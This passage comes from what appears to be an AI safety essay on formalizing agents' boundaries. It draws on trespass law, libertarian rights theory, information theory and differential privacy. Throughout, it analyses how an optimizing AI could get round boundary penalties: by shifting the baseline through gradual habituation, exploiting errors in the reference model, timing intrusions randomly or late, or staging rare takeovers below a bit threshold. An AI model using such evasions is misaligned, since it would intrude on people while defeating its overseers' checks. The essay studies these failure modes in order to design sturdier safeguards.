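American law has the same difficulty with a much older baseline. In *Kyllo*, the Court also sought to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment in 1791. Nobody then had a phone that recorded their movements, so the justices in *Chatrie* had to decide how the old standard applied to such records. The majority saw the records as a new means of the pervasive surveillance that the amendment was meant to prevent. Gorsuch treated them as Chatrie's personal property, which the amendment's text protects. Justice Alito, in dissent, replied that for the country's first century an order to hand over documents was not a search. Freezing a baseline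 stops it from drifting, but people still have to interpret it, and they have more room to disagree as the world changes.

Even occasional updates to the baseline give the AI an opportunity to shift it. In the one-bit example, a single refit when the rate reaches 50% cuts the total divergence from 6.50 bits to 3.25. More frequent updates keep the model closer to how people live, but they also build more of the AI's past influence into the baseline. It would be safer to update at times the AI can't predict and to use evidence it hasn't influenced.

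### Using a reference the system cannot influence

Designers can freeze the policy that produces the comparison instead of a description of people. Carroll and colleagues do this with the recommender that chooses at random. The "natural" preferences it produces can change over time, so the baseline doesn't penalise every change in taste. The recommender being judged can't alter these preferences, because they are the ones people would have if it had never made a recommendation.

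This is the best of the defences for a system whose effects designers can simulate. But designers never observe the comparison world, so they have to estimate it. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the true model of their users with one learned from past choices, the combined score of the unpenalised long-term recommender was estimated at 8.91 instead of 6.33. Scores from the learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly. A recommender trained with a penalty based on the learned model scored 15.52 by the true measure, compared with 3.36 for one trained the same way without a penalty. These results are encouraging, but the simulated users were much simpler than people, and a stronger optimizer might exploit the model's errors.

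The choice of reference policy also matters. Random recommendations influence people too, so the result is not entirely "natural". Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and understand everything on offer, but nobody can collect that data. They also accept that staying close to a trusted reference will penalise some harmless changes, and presumably some good ones.

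Designers could avoid some of the guesswork by comparing users with people the system has never reached. The comparison would show whether everyone's habits were changing or only those of users. But the comparison group would be hard to maintain, because a widely used AI would influence non-users indirectly through the people they talk to, and fewer people would remain unreached each year.

### Removing the reason to move it

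Another approach is to arrange the AI's objective so that moving the baseline earns it nothing. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for what they call delicate state, parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The system chooses an action a to maximise:

U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the reward, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is how the delicate state Z would have developed under that default. The system still gets credit for what its action achieves by other routes, but none for what it achieves by changing Z. This is called a path-specific objective.

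In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path by a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

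For boundaries, the delicate state would be whatever sets the standard, such as people's expectations, their willingness to agree or the model used for comparison. An AI would then calculate its penalty as if it had not influenced how that state developed. It could still raise the rate of intrusion one point at a time, but doing so would no longer reduce the penalty for later intrusions.

This partly answers a worry from a commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. The commenter compared patching holes in the definition of a boundary to keeping an AI in a box by patching the holes people can find, and argued that an AI cleverer than its designers would find others. The commenter concluded that it's better to build an AI that doesn't want to cause the harm. A path-specific objective removes one reason to cause it, but only for the routes that the designers have identified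 as delicate.

An optimizer with no motive to move the baseline can still move it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Three ways of setting the default all slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and all were about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. The simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. Such stability seems less likely in someone who spends hours a day with a single AI.

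Another gap is that the agent can exploit changes it causes by accident. If it accidentally pushes the person into the river, it will then take the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. But the gap matters more for boundaries than in the ice cream example, because an AI that had accidentally got someone used to intrusion could take advantage of that, unless the designers calculated the default from a time before the accident.

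The calculation is also difficult because, beyond a single time step, experiments can't establish how much of an action's effect travels through the delicate state. Designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but can't easily check in the real world.

### Measuring access instead of behaviour

Worst-case capacity, the most information that a route into the agent could carry, doesn't depend on what usually happens. An AI can't lower it by intruding gradually, getting a person used to the intrusion, or winning their agreement.

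Capacity can reveal when an AI opens a new route into a person, although it can't be used to judge the AI's conduct, as the one-bit agent showed. If an AI fits someone with an implant that accepts eight different commands without error, it adds 3 bits of capacity per command, even if it never sends one. Designers could require human approval for any such increase, but this would mean approving every pacemaker and insulin pump. The rule would also do nothing about routes that already exist. An AI with a syringe can already reach a person's bloodstream, and one that talks to people can already reach their beliefs.

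## Whether violation is a line or a quantity

A rule requiring approval for every new route into a person would treat violation as a line, because any increase in capacity, however small, would trigger it. A penalty on infiltration treats violation as a quantity, so each extra bit adds a little to the penalty. The choice between these approaches affects what an AI may do when a crossing is very small, and whether it may cross one person's boundary to protect someone else's.

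### The case for a line

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gives the best-known argument for treating rights as lines. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do even when breaking them would prevent more violations by other people. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which adds up the rights violations in a society, weighted by seriousness, and tries to minimize the total. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will kill people and burn their homes unless the authorities punish somebody. A utilitarian of rights would punish an innocent man, because violating his rights would prevent many worse violations, but Nozick's side constraints forbid it.

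His reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The innocent man gets nothing in return for his punishment.

Unlike a side constraint, a penalty in an AI's objective does not rule out violations. If the penalty is λ times the size of a violation, the AI will commit the violation whenever the reward is large enough, and raising λ only raises the reward required. Nozick considers giving one's own violations infinite weight, but calls such ways of turning constraints into goals "gimmicky". Infinite weight also fails when every available action has some chance of causing a violation, because every action then has an expected score of minus infinity and the AI cannot rank them. Critch likewise thinks it is a mistake to combine a job's limits and its goal in one objective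 function.

The law of trespass draws a line of this kind. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company hauled a mobile home across an elderly couple's snow-covered field because it was the easiest delivery route, even though the couple had refused permission. The company did no damage to the land, but a jury awarded the couple one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the award. The court doubted that a one-dollar award and a $30 penalty would stop the company from doing it again. A small fixed penalty would not deter an optimizer either.

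Lines also make rules easier to state and check. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) credits the "increasingly formalized bright lines" of the law with much of the historical reduction in bad things. Dalrymple would like a formal property that an automated checker could test an AI's plans against before the AI is deployed. He now considers the paper, an early draft, largely outdated.

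### The case for a quantity

If any leak counts as a violation, every agent's boundary is already violated, because every real boundary leaks. Zarncke's search for agents tolerates a small leak ε for this reason, and Zarncke argues that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit set by how fast any influence can travel.

Zarncke's simulations suggest another reason to tolerate some leakage. When simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into a single agent because they failed a strict test of independence. By the same test, a couple who share a kitchen might count as one agent, in which case poison that one gave the other would not cross a boundary.

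Zarncke's other reason, that an agent can't learn without leaks, is less convincing, because learning through perception doesn't count as infiltration in Critch's model.

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, turns the strength of a boundary into a number between 0 and 1:

density = 1 − I(inside; environment | blanket) / I(inside; environment)

Here I stands for mutual information. The denominator is the information the inside and the environment share, and the numerator is what they still share once we know the state of the blanket. If they share 4 bits and 1 bit remains, the density is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A density of 1 means that the blanket separates them perfectly, so the ordinary all-or-nothing Markov blanket is a limiting case.

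Possati uses density to study how agents move and learn, but it would be a poor measure of violation because it is a proportion. Suppose the 1 remaining bit comes from a sedative that an AI slips into someone's food. If the AI then shows them television until they share 100 bits with their surroundings, the density rises to 0.99, though the sedative still lets in 1 bit. The formula can also give a negative number when two sources carry information only in combination. Possati's algorithm raises negative results to a fixed minimum, which would hide the difference between a bad violation and a far worse one. A graded standard for violations therefore needs an absolute amount, such as bits, rather than a proportion.

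The moral argument for treating violation as a quantity doesn't depend on physics. In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, the philosopher David Sobel points out that you may take someone's tennis racket without permission if that is the only way to save Joe's life, but you may not take their kidney. Both acts infringe the owner's rights, but taking the kidney would need a greater good to justify it, so the size of an infringement matters.

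### Breath, alcohol and smoke

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono asks about breath, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol. These cases are a good test of both the view that violation is a line and the view that it is a quantity. If any flow across the boundary is a violation, breathing near other people is forbidden. A graded standard can treat the three cases differently, but it doesn't determine where between a little ethanol and a lot the violation begins.

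Libertarian philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Many hold that people own themselves and so have strong rights against any unwanted effect on their bodies. In 1970 Murray Rothbard applied this strictly to air pollution, writing that the remedy was simply to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air. The philosopher Peter Railton thought the picture of people set apart by "propertylike boundaries" did not suit creatures who share an environment.

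Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If each itch infringes a right, and each infringement is as hard to justify as taking a kidney, then most industry and transport is impermissible.

Two assumptions produce this result, and Sobel's other essay names them:

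- **No Lower Limit.** Any harmful crossing without consent infringes a right, however small the harm.
- **All Infringements are Equal.** Every infringement needs the same amount of social good to justify it.

Sobel would give up the second assumption. On his view, the itch still infringes your rights, but the benefits of transport can justify it, whereas they couldn't justify taking your kidney. This is still a theory of rights, because it can forbid harming one person even to spare others five times as much harm. Freiman (2016), in *Trivial Rights Infringements*, goes further. When a car leaves a driveway, a few particles of its exhaust may settle in a neighbour's lungs. He argues that this is permissible because it does trivial harm at most and produces a larger social gain. He takes the example as a reason to move towards utilitarianism, and notes that Rawls's liberal theory has the same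 difficulty, since it also protects bodily integrity.

If the seriousness of a violation matters, it has to be measured. Sobel considers an objective scale and a scale based on how much the person minds. An objective scale ignores the owner's view, which fits poorly with the idea that people own themselves. A scale based on minding gives a great deal of protection to anyone who objects to everything and little to people who don't object much, who might include a woman who has got used to her husband's violence. Counting the bits that cross a boundary gives an objective scale, but it doesn't measure seriousness. An infected person's breath might start a pandemic while carrying no more bits across the boundary than a healthy person's.

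Eric Mack, a libertarian, defends strong rights by arguing that minor intrusions don't violate them. He says a sensible account of rights must leave people "moral elbow room" to exercise them. If your neighbours' rights forbade you to start your car or light a barbecue, your own rights would be worth little. On this view, the barbecue smoke still crosses your neighbours' boundary in the information-theoretic sense, but it doesn't violate their rights.

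This seems a better reply than ignoring small harms, because it gives a reason for the exception, but it is harder to extend to AI systems. People can't live without breathing out, and most would find life difficult without transport or heating. An AI system has no comparable need to affect people's bodies, so its elbow room might be much smaller than a neighbour's. The argument also covers one barbecue more easily than a million identical systems that each leak a little.

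Other attempts to exempt small crossings face objections. Rothbard later narrowed invasion to crossings that interfere with an owner's use or enjoyment of their property, which would exempt radio waves passing through a house. But an owner could say that she can't enjoy a house full of radio waves. An article from the Mises Institute discusses whether even switching on the lights at home violates a neighbour's rights. It reports that Nicola Mulkeen objects to exempting trivial harms, asking where it leads if something of value can outweigh a minor crossing. Sobel can answer that it leads to a sliding scale, on which a more harmful crossing needs a greater good to justify it.

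*Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership* (Flanigan 2020) summarises critics' wider charge that self-ownership relies on vague moral terms and has implausible implications once those terms are made precise. Vagueness alone is not a strong objection to using a line. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, while Utah chose 0.05%. Neither figure marks a natural break, but a driver can find out which one applies. A legislature can pick a number because people need one. A theory of natural rights can do so less easily, since it is supposed to describe rights that people already have.

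### How nuisance law grades interference

The law uses a graded rule alongside the strict one. Nuisance covers smoke, noise, smells and other interference with someone's use of their land, and a claimant normally has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Courts usually judge whether it is substantial by how it would affect an ordinary person rather than an unusually tolerant or sensitive one. They may consider how useful the activity is when deciding whether the interference is unreasonable.

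Trespass law sometimes treats violation as a matter of degree when very small particles cross a property line. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), people living near a copper smelter sued over microscopic airborne metals that had settled on their land. The Washington Supreme Court accepted that such particles could amount to a trespass, but required proof of actual and substantial damage, so landowners could not sue merely because particles too small to see had landed on their property.

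A drawback of grading violations is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation and allow it to continue. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant damaged nearby homes. New York's highest court found a nuisance but let the plant keep operating if it paid the owners permanent damages, which the trial court had put at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant. A dissenting judge objected that this amounted to licensing a continuing wrong. An AI with a penalty proportional to infiltration would face a similar trade-off, but its victims might receive no compensation.

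In *Jefferson Meets Coase*, Claeys describes a broader version of this disagreement. Lawyers used to assume that tort law, which includes trespass and nuisance, secured personal rights with a moral basis, but economic analysis has largely displaced that view among scholars. On the economic approach, the cement plant case is about costs, while on the older view the court also has to explain why the homeowners should have to sell.

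### Slight risks

Many actions only risk crossing a boundary. Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation. One natural answer is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size and set a limit on the result. The limit might be the size of the smallest certain harm that violates a right.

Suppose the smallest harm that violates a right is the theft of a pin worth a penny. If we value a life at £2 million, you could then expose someone to a risk of death of just under one in 200 million without violating their rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing anything at all violates a right, so there is no smallest harm and the limit on permissible risk falls to zero. Sobel concludes that, on this view, flying a plane over someone violates their rights even if it has only a one in a trillion chance of crashing into them.

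Nozick suspected that any cut-off other than 0 or 1 looks arbitrary because we start with a continuous scale of probabilities and ask where on it to draw the line. A better theory might use some other consideration to choose the point, or might not sort actions by probability at all. He knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind. Mack's idea of elbow room looks like an attempt at such a theory, since it starts from what people need to be free to do.

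Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, proposed that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death because everyone gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick replies that children who die from these risks never get their share of the benefit. The exchange looks even less fair when an AI imposes the risk, because the people exposed to it don't impose a similar risk in return. Nozick thinks that paying people for each risk they bear would be fairer but that administering the payments would cost too much. Computers have made such record-keeping cheaper since 1974, but somebody would still have to set the price of each risk.

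### Near zero, and the worst-off citizen

Dalrymple uses both a line and a quantity. Under his deontic sufficiency hypothesis, certain features, which might include boundary violations, need only stay near 0, and existing science makes it feasible, with high probability, to bring them all the way to 0. The target is therefore exactly 0, but a small miss need not be catastrophic.

This is more forgiving than a strict line, which suits its purpose. *Safety First* explains that safety requires only preventing actively harmful outcomes, which is hopefully easier than getting an AI to share all human values. Carbon dioxide from someone's breath doesn't threaten humanity's survival, but one secret operation on one patient doesn't either, so "near 0" can be enough for existential safety and still permit serious wrongs to individuals. Dalrymple also says in a footnote that, while the AI is building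 planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count as violations.

His proposal for a "night watchman" gives more protection to individuals. The name comes from Nozick's term for a minimal state that only protects its citizens against force, theft and fraud. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes him describing the night watchman as a single very powerful AI that ensures a baseline of security for its citizens and does nothing else. Its utility is the lowest score of any citizen, based on how far their boundaries are violated and how far they fall short of basic access to natural resources. The score is zero when there is no violation and negative when there is one.

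Leaving resources aside, and writing vᵢ for the size of the violation that person i suffers, this is:

U = minᵢ(−vᵢ) = −(the largest vᵢ)

The AI therefore can't make up for a severe violation of one person by sparing many others a mild one. It also gets no credit for making anyone happier, so it has no reason to violate one person for the enjoyment of the rest.

But only the worst violation matters. If one citizen suffers a violation of size 100 that nobody can reverse, the AI faces no penalty for letting everyone else suffer violations of size 99. A natural fix is to compare outcomes by the worst-off person first, then the second worst-off, and so on, so that the others still matter when the AI can't help the worst-off. Counting only violations that the AI causes would also help, but once the AI had seriously violated one person, it would again face no penalty for smaller violations of others.

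The formula also needs a rule for risk, which Dalrymple's short statement doesn't give. Suppose an AI exposes each of 10 million people to an independent one in a million chance of a violation of size 100. If we average over each person's risk and then take the minimum across people, the score is −0.0001, which looks harmless. If we instead take the minimum in each possible outcome and then average over outcomes, the score is about −99.995, because somebody will almost certainly suffer the violation.

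Under the first method, a plan that will violate ten people's boundaries on average is acceptable as long as nobody knows in advance who they will be. Under the second, the same plan is almost exactly as bad as choosing one victim and violating their boundary for certain, but this method would also rule out ordinary road traffic. Neither method solves Nozick's problem of slight risks, and it would be a mistake to choose between them by accident when writing the code.

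Critch's electrician example suggests another mixed position, in which crossing a line calls for a closer look but something other than the amount of information determines whether it was a violation. The electrician's joke and the email sent through the thermostat both fall outside the agreed job, but Critch thinks the email would be a violation even if it only asked your mother to bring some wire cutters. The number of bits can't explain the difference, since the joke might contain more information than the email. The difference is that the email speaks in your name, which you haven't authorized the electrician to do.

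### Where the two sides part

Anyone who accepts a threshold is already drawing a line on a quantity, so the labels matter less than how a standard combines violations. Suppose that in case A, a million people each suffer a crossing of size 0.001, and in case B, one person suffers a crossing of size 100. These rules rank the two cases as follows:

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
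| Count everyone with any crossing | 1,000,000 | 1 | A |
| Add up the sizes | 1,000 | 100 | A |
| Count everyone above a threshold of 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Take the largest size | 0.001 | 100 | B |

Suppose case A is a million people breathing a trace of smoke and case B is a poisoning. Case A is worse under the strictest line and the simplest quantity, while case B is worse under a line with a threshold and Dalrymple's minimum. The last two rules give the better answer.

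Thresholds work less well when many small crossings reach the same person. Suppose a thousand factories each send a crossing of size 0.1 to one woman, for a total of 100. If the threshold of 1 applies to each act, no factory has violated her boundary. If it applies to the total she receives, her boundary has been violated, but any one factory that stopped would reduce the total only to 99.9.

Nozick describes the same difficulty with risks. Banning every risky act would be needlessly strict, since some could continue without harm, but choosing which may continue seems to require a central authority. Such an authority might allow trains and forbid an equally risky game of Russian roulette, because trains are more valuable. He also notes that a polluter who imposes a cost of 20 cents on every American has little to fear from individual lawsuits. With about 340 million people, the total would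 be $68 million. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected.

For AI systems, a running total of boundary crossings for each person would be better than a threshold for each act. A developer whose system deals with the same person a thousand times can keep that total more easily than a thousand separate factories can. The total would still miss crossings by other developers' systems unless the developers shared records, and those records would reveal a lot about that person. An optimizer might also treat any allowance as something to use up.

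The other real disagreement is over whether an AI may violate some people's boundaries to protect someone else's. Suppose an AI can save one person from a violation of size 10 only by imposing a violation of size 9 on each of a thousand others. An AI that minimises the total would refuse, because the total would rise from 10 to 9,000. Dalrymple's night watchman would impose the smaller violations, because the worst violation would fall from 10 to 9. A side constraint would forbid the AI from imposing any of them.

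In the mob case, an AI minimising the total would punish the innocent man. The night watchman would too, if the man's punishment were less severe than the worst thing the mob would do. If both were deaths of equal severity, the night watchman would be indifferent between killing him and letting the mob kill twenty people. Taking the minimum over citizens therefore protects whoever is worst off, but doesn't give anyone a right against being used to protect others.

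A graded view can include that right, as Sobel's does by forbidding many trades that would reduce total harm. Absolute constraints also have a drawback. Sobel reports that Peter Vallentyne, a self-described "reluctant absolutist", thinks it unjust to injure one person slightly even to save millions of lives. Nozick mostly avoids the question of whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

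For people, Sobel's position seems the most plausible. For an AI system, there is good reason to set a much higher threshold for violating one person to protect others, because the AI would be relying on its own forecast that the violation will protect them. An optimizer that gains from a violation also gains from a forecast that justifies it. The AI could have some discretion over small crossings, since a mistake about someone's tennis racket is easy to put right, but it should have almost none over large ones.

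## What a threshold in bits would guarantee

Any limit on small crossings, whether per act or in total, needs a number. Computer scientists who study how programs leak secrets have a sensible test for such a number. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Geoffrey Smith (2009) argues that if a theory counts x bits of leakage, x should help us calculate how bad the resulting threat could be. Zero bits must mean no leak, and the difference between 2 bits and 3 must also mean something.

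A limit on infiltration partly passes this test, because it also limits how much the environment can change the probabilities of events inside the agent.

### From bits to probabilities

Suppose Ana knows an agent's current inside, actions and perceptions, and Ben knows all that and the state of the environment too. Each of them gives a probability for some event inside the agent at the next step, such as falling asleep. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far apart their forecasts can be. If infiltration at that step is I bits, then:

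average gap ≤ √(I × ln 2 / 2)

For 0.01 bits the right side is 0.059. If Ana always says 30%, Ben's figure will differ from hers by about 6 percentage points at most, on average. The limit holds for every internal event, so nobody has to list the events that matter. Other thresholds give these limits:

| Infiltration in one step (bits) | Largest average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1 |
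| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 1 | 59 |
| 2.9 or more | 100 |

A shift of 6 points hardly matters if the event is a certain song coming into the agent's head, but it matters a great deal if the event is a heart attack. To keep the shift to one in a million with this inequality, the threshold would have to be about three trillionths of a bit. A looser threshold would do for an event we know to be rare, but then we need another baseline for how often the event normally happens.

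The guarantee also weakens over time. Over a longer period, we can compare the agent's actual history with its history in a sealed world, where the agent follows the best rule that ignores the environment and everything else works as before. Pinsker's inequality applies to whole histories if we replace I with the total infiltration. At 0.01 bits a step, the total reaches 2.9 bits after 289 steps, which is less than five minutes if a step lasts one second. After that, the inequality doesn't limit how much the two histories can differ.

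### A takeover once in a million steps

Pinsker's inequality limits only the average gap, so a rare disaster can stay below the threshold. Suppose the intruder now has a one in a million chance at each step of gaining complete control of the one-bit agent. Infiltration is then about 0.00002 bits a step, nearly 500 times below a threshold of 0.01.

On the step when the intruder arrives, Ana thinks a takeover is almost impossible and Ben knows it is happening, so their forecasts differ by nearly 100 percentage points. Their forecasts are almost identical on every other step, so the average difference is tiny.

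A threshold of 0.01 bits would permit a takeover about once every 1,160 steps. With one-second steps, somebody could seize control of the agent about every 19 minutes without exceeding the threshold.

Infiltration depends on how unpredictable the intruder's choices are, not on how much of the agent the intruder controls, so even the takeover of a whole brain or computer can involve far less than one bit. An intruder who always installs the same program adds nothing to the 0.00002 bits. One who picks at random among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs raises the total only to about 0.001 bits.

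A stricter rule would apply the threshold to each state of the environment separately instead of averaging over them. It would catch the takeover, because the divergence between Ben's forecast and Ana's on that step is 19.9 bits. However, the rule gets more lenient as intrusions become more common. An intrusion on half of all steps scores 1 bit, and a constant one scores zero, just as it does with infiltration.

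### Adding up the steps

Critch left open how to combine the steps, and the choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, one agent suffers a steady leak of 0.001 bits a step. Another suffers a single intrusion of 5 bits, at a step fixed in advance, when somebody installs one of 32 equally likely commands.

| How the steps are combined | Steady leak (bits) | Single intrusion (bits) | Worse case |
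|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 | Leak |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Leak |
| Maximum | 0.001 | 5 | Intrusion |

Critch doesn't mention the sum as an option, but over a fixed period it ranks cases in the same order as the average. Applying Pinsker's inequality to a whole history also requires the sum.

The maximum seems better suited to sudden attacks and the sum to slow poisoning, but an optimizer could keep the maximum low by striking at a random time. If the intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking at each step, the expected number of intrusions of the same kind over the period is still one, but infiltration never exceeds 0.002 bits. The maximum stays this low because it is taken over time, after the formula has averaged over whether the intruder strikes at each step. The sum works better here because it rises from 5 bits to about 20.

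A single 5-bit intrusion averages 0.0005 bits per step over 10,000 steps but only 0.000005 over a million, so an AI could behave well for a long time and then intrude while keeping its average below the threshold.

A discounted average has a different weakness. Because it gives later steps less weight, an AI penalized by it has a reason to put off its worst intrusions. If each step counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the 5-bit intrusion scores higher than the steady leak only if it happens in roughly the first 1,600 steps. At step 5,000 it scores about 0.00003 bits, against 0.001 for the leak.

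The sum is the hardest of the four to evade, but any steady leak will eventually exceed a fixed limit on it, so someone would have to choose a period for the limit, such as a day or a year. It would also make sense to limit the maximum separately, since a person who can safely absorb 10 bits over a year may not be able to absorb them safely in a second.

### Equal leaks and unequal dangers

Even when the number of bits is agreed and each act is judged on its own, the count can rank two acts in the wrong order. Smith's paper gives an example from computer security, in which a program handles a secret number and produces an output that an attacker can see. The secret here is a random 64-bit number, though Smith's argument also covers other lengths.

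The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The partial program prints only the last 9 bits of the secret. Measured by mutual information, the partial program leaks slightly more. But the all-or-nothing program gives an attacker about a 1 in 8 chance of learning the secret exactly, while the partial program reveals nothing about the other 55 bits.

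| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 bits | 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Partial | 9 bits | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 9 bits |

The last column gives the measure that Smith proposes instead. It compares the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance after / chance before)

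Before seeing anything, the attacker has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing the secret. The all-or-nothing program multiplies that chance by about 2⁶¹, so it leaks about 61 bits. The measure passes Smith's test by construction, because anyone who knows the leakage and the starting chance can work out the attacker's new chance. A later paper, *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, also describes mutual information as unsuitable when the attacker gets a single try.

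Measuring infiltration the same way, by how much knowing the environment improves the best guess about the agent's next state, would make the rare takeover harder to detect. Without knowing the environment, one can guess "no takeover" and be right 999,999 times in a million. Knowing the environment raises this to certainty, a gain of 0.0000014 bits, which is about a fifteenth of the mutual information. Smith's measure works for secrets because they are hard to guess at the start, but the next state of an agent that is usually left alone is easy to guess.

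Smith also acknowledges the limits of any single number. Consider a third program that always prints everything except the secret's last 3 bits. Its min-entropy leakage is also 61 bits. An attacker who gets eight guesses would prefer this program, since it always narrows the secret down to eight values. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell when it has revealed the secret and can wait until then to guess.

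A threshold of 1 bit per act would also treat two series of acts alike even when one reveals far more than the other. By Smith's measure, checking whether a secret equals a particular number leaks 1 bit, and so does checking whether it is larger than a particular number. But 64 well-chosen checks of size reveal a 64-bit secret completely, while 64 guesses at its exact value leave the attacker with about a 1 in 280 quadrillion chance of knowing it.

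Later researchers generalized Smith's measure so that an analyst can specify what the attacker gains from each guess. The equivalent for boundaries would be a list of how much each internal change harms the agent. A threshold based on this list could track danger much better, but whoever wrote the list would have to decide what is bad for people.

### Differential privacy as a working threshold

Organisations already publish statistics under a formal limit on information flow, called differential privacy. A statistician adds random noise to the results of an analysis so that they depend very little on any one person's data. The baseline is the same analysis without that person's record. In the usual definition, every possible set of results must satisfy:

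P(results with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(results without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and if ε and δ are both 0 the results reveal nothing about anyone. (This ε has nothing to do with the leak that Zarncke tolerates when searching for agents.)

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) defines the "privacy loss" of a result as the logarithm of how much more likely the record makes that result. The mean privacy loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and infiltration is an average of such divergences, so the two are closely related. But with δ set to 0, differential privacy limits the loss for every result, not just the mean, so it also rules out rare catastrophic losses that a low mean would allow.

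The guarantee also holds for every possible dataset, so it is a property of the algorithm and doesn't require choosing a distribution over datasets. This avoids one version of the problem of choosing φ.

A positive δ can allow a person's record to be fully exposed. As Sarwate and colleagues note, a program that publishes one record chosen at random from n people satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. With a million people, δ would be one in a million, yet every use of the program would expose somebody completely. Practitioners therefore usually choose a δ far smaller than 1/n. A boundary threshold that tolerated rare exceptions would need similar care, especially if one AI system dealt with millions of people.

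Privacy losses add up over repeated use. If someone runs k analyses on the same data, each with a limit of ε, the simplest accounting gives a total limit of kε. Tighter methods often give smaller totals. Practitioners call the total allowed loss a "privacy budget". Boundaries would need a running total of this kind, which has a clear meaning at every point.

### How people choose ε

With δ at 0, ε has a direct interpretation in terms of betting odds. An attacker who suspects that a certain person's record is in the data can multiply the odds by at most e^ε after seeing the results. Starting from a 10% suspicion, the limits are:

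| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 7 | 1,100 | 99.2% |
| 19.61 | 330 million | Almost 100% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may learn much less, but a bound of almost 100% guarantees little. *Ted is writing things*, a blog that covers differential privacy, discusses why values as large as ε = 7 are fairly common in practice.

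The bottom row is the value for the 2020 US census. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced a final total of 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the bureau had used 0.25 in an early test on data from Rhode Island, and the noise made the results useless. In October 2019 it tried 4 for people and 2 for housing, and users found substantial errors for small places and small population groups. By April 2021 the total was 12.2.

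The bureau's reasons for the last increase all concern accuracy, such as better counts for small places, tribal areas and racial groups. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had complained that early versions were inaccurate, told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The National Academies wrote more cautiously that the protection people actually get at such values is "harder to know".

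The bureau also required some published figures, such as state totals, to match the collected data exactly. The National Academies point out that these exemptions increase the risk of disclosure. A boundary threshold has a much larger built-in exemption for perception.

The bureau had no agreed standard to guide its choice. In an older series of blog posts, NIST, the US standards institute, reported that researchers had recommended ε values around 1, but that there was still no consensus on what ε means or how to set it. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, say ε is hard to set because it's unclear what a given value implies for the people in a particular dataset.

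NIST published its final guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), in March 2025. It covers the factors that affect whether a guarantee means anything in practice, along with common pitfalls it calls privacy hazards. At the time, NIST described differential privacy as relatively mature but held back by a lack of standards.

The Census Bureau has since abandoned the method for new statistics, though the published 2020 data remain unchanged. An order in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), in force since 4 June 2026, forbids the bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The bureau must now prefer coarser figures, such as rounded numbers and age ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes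 the change to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

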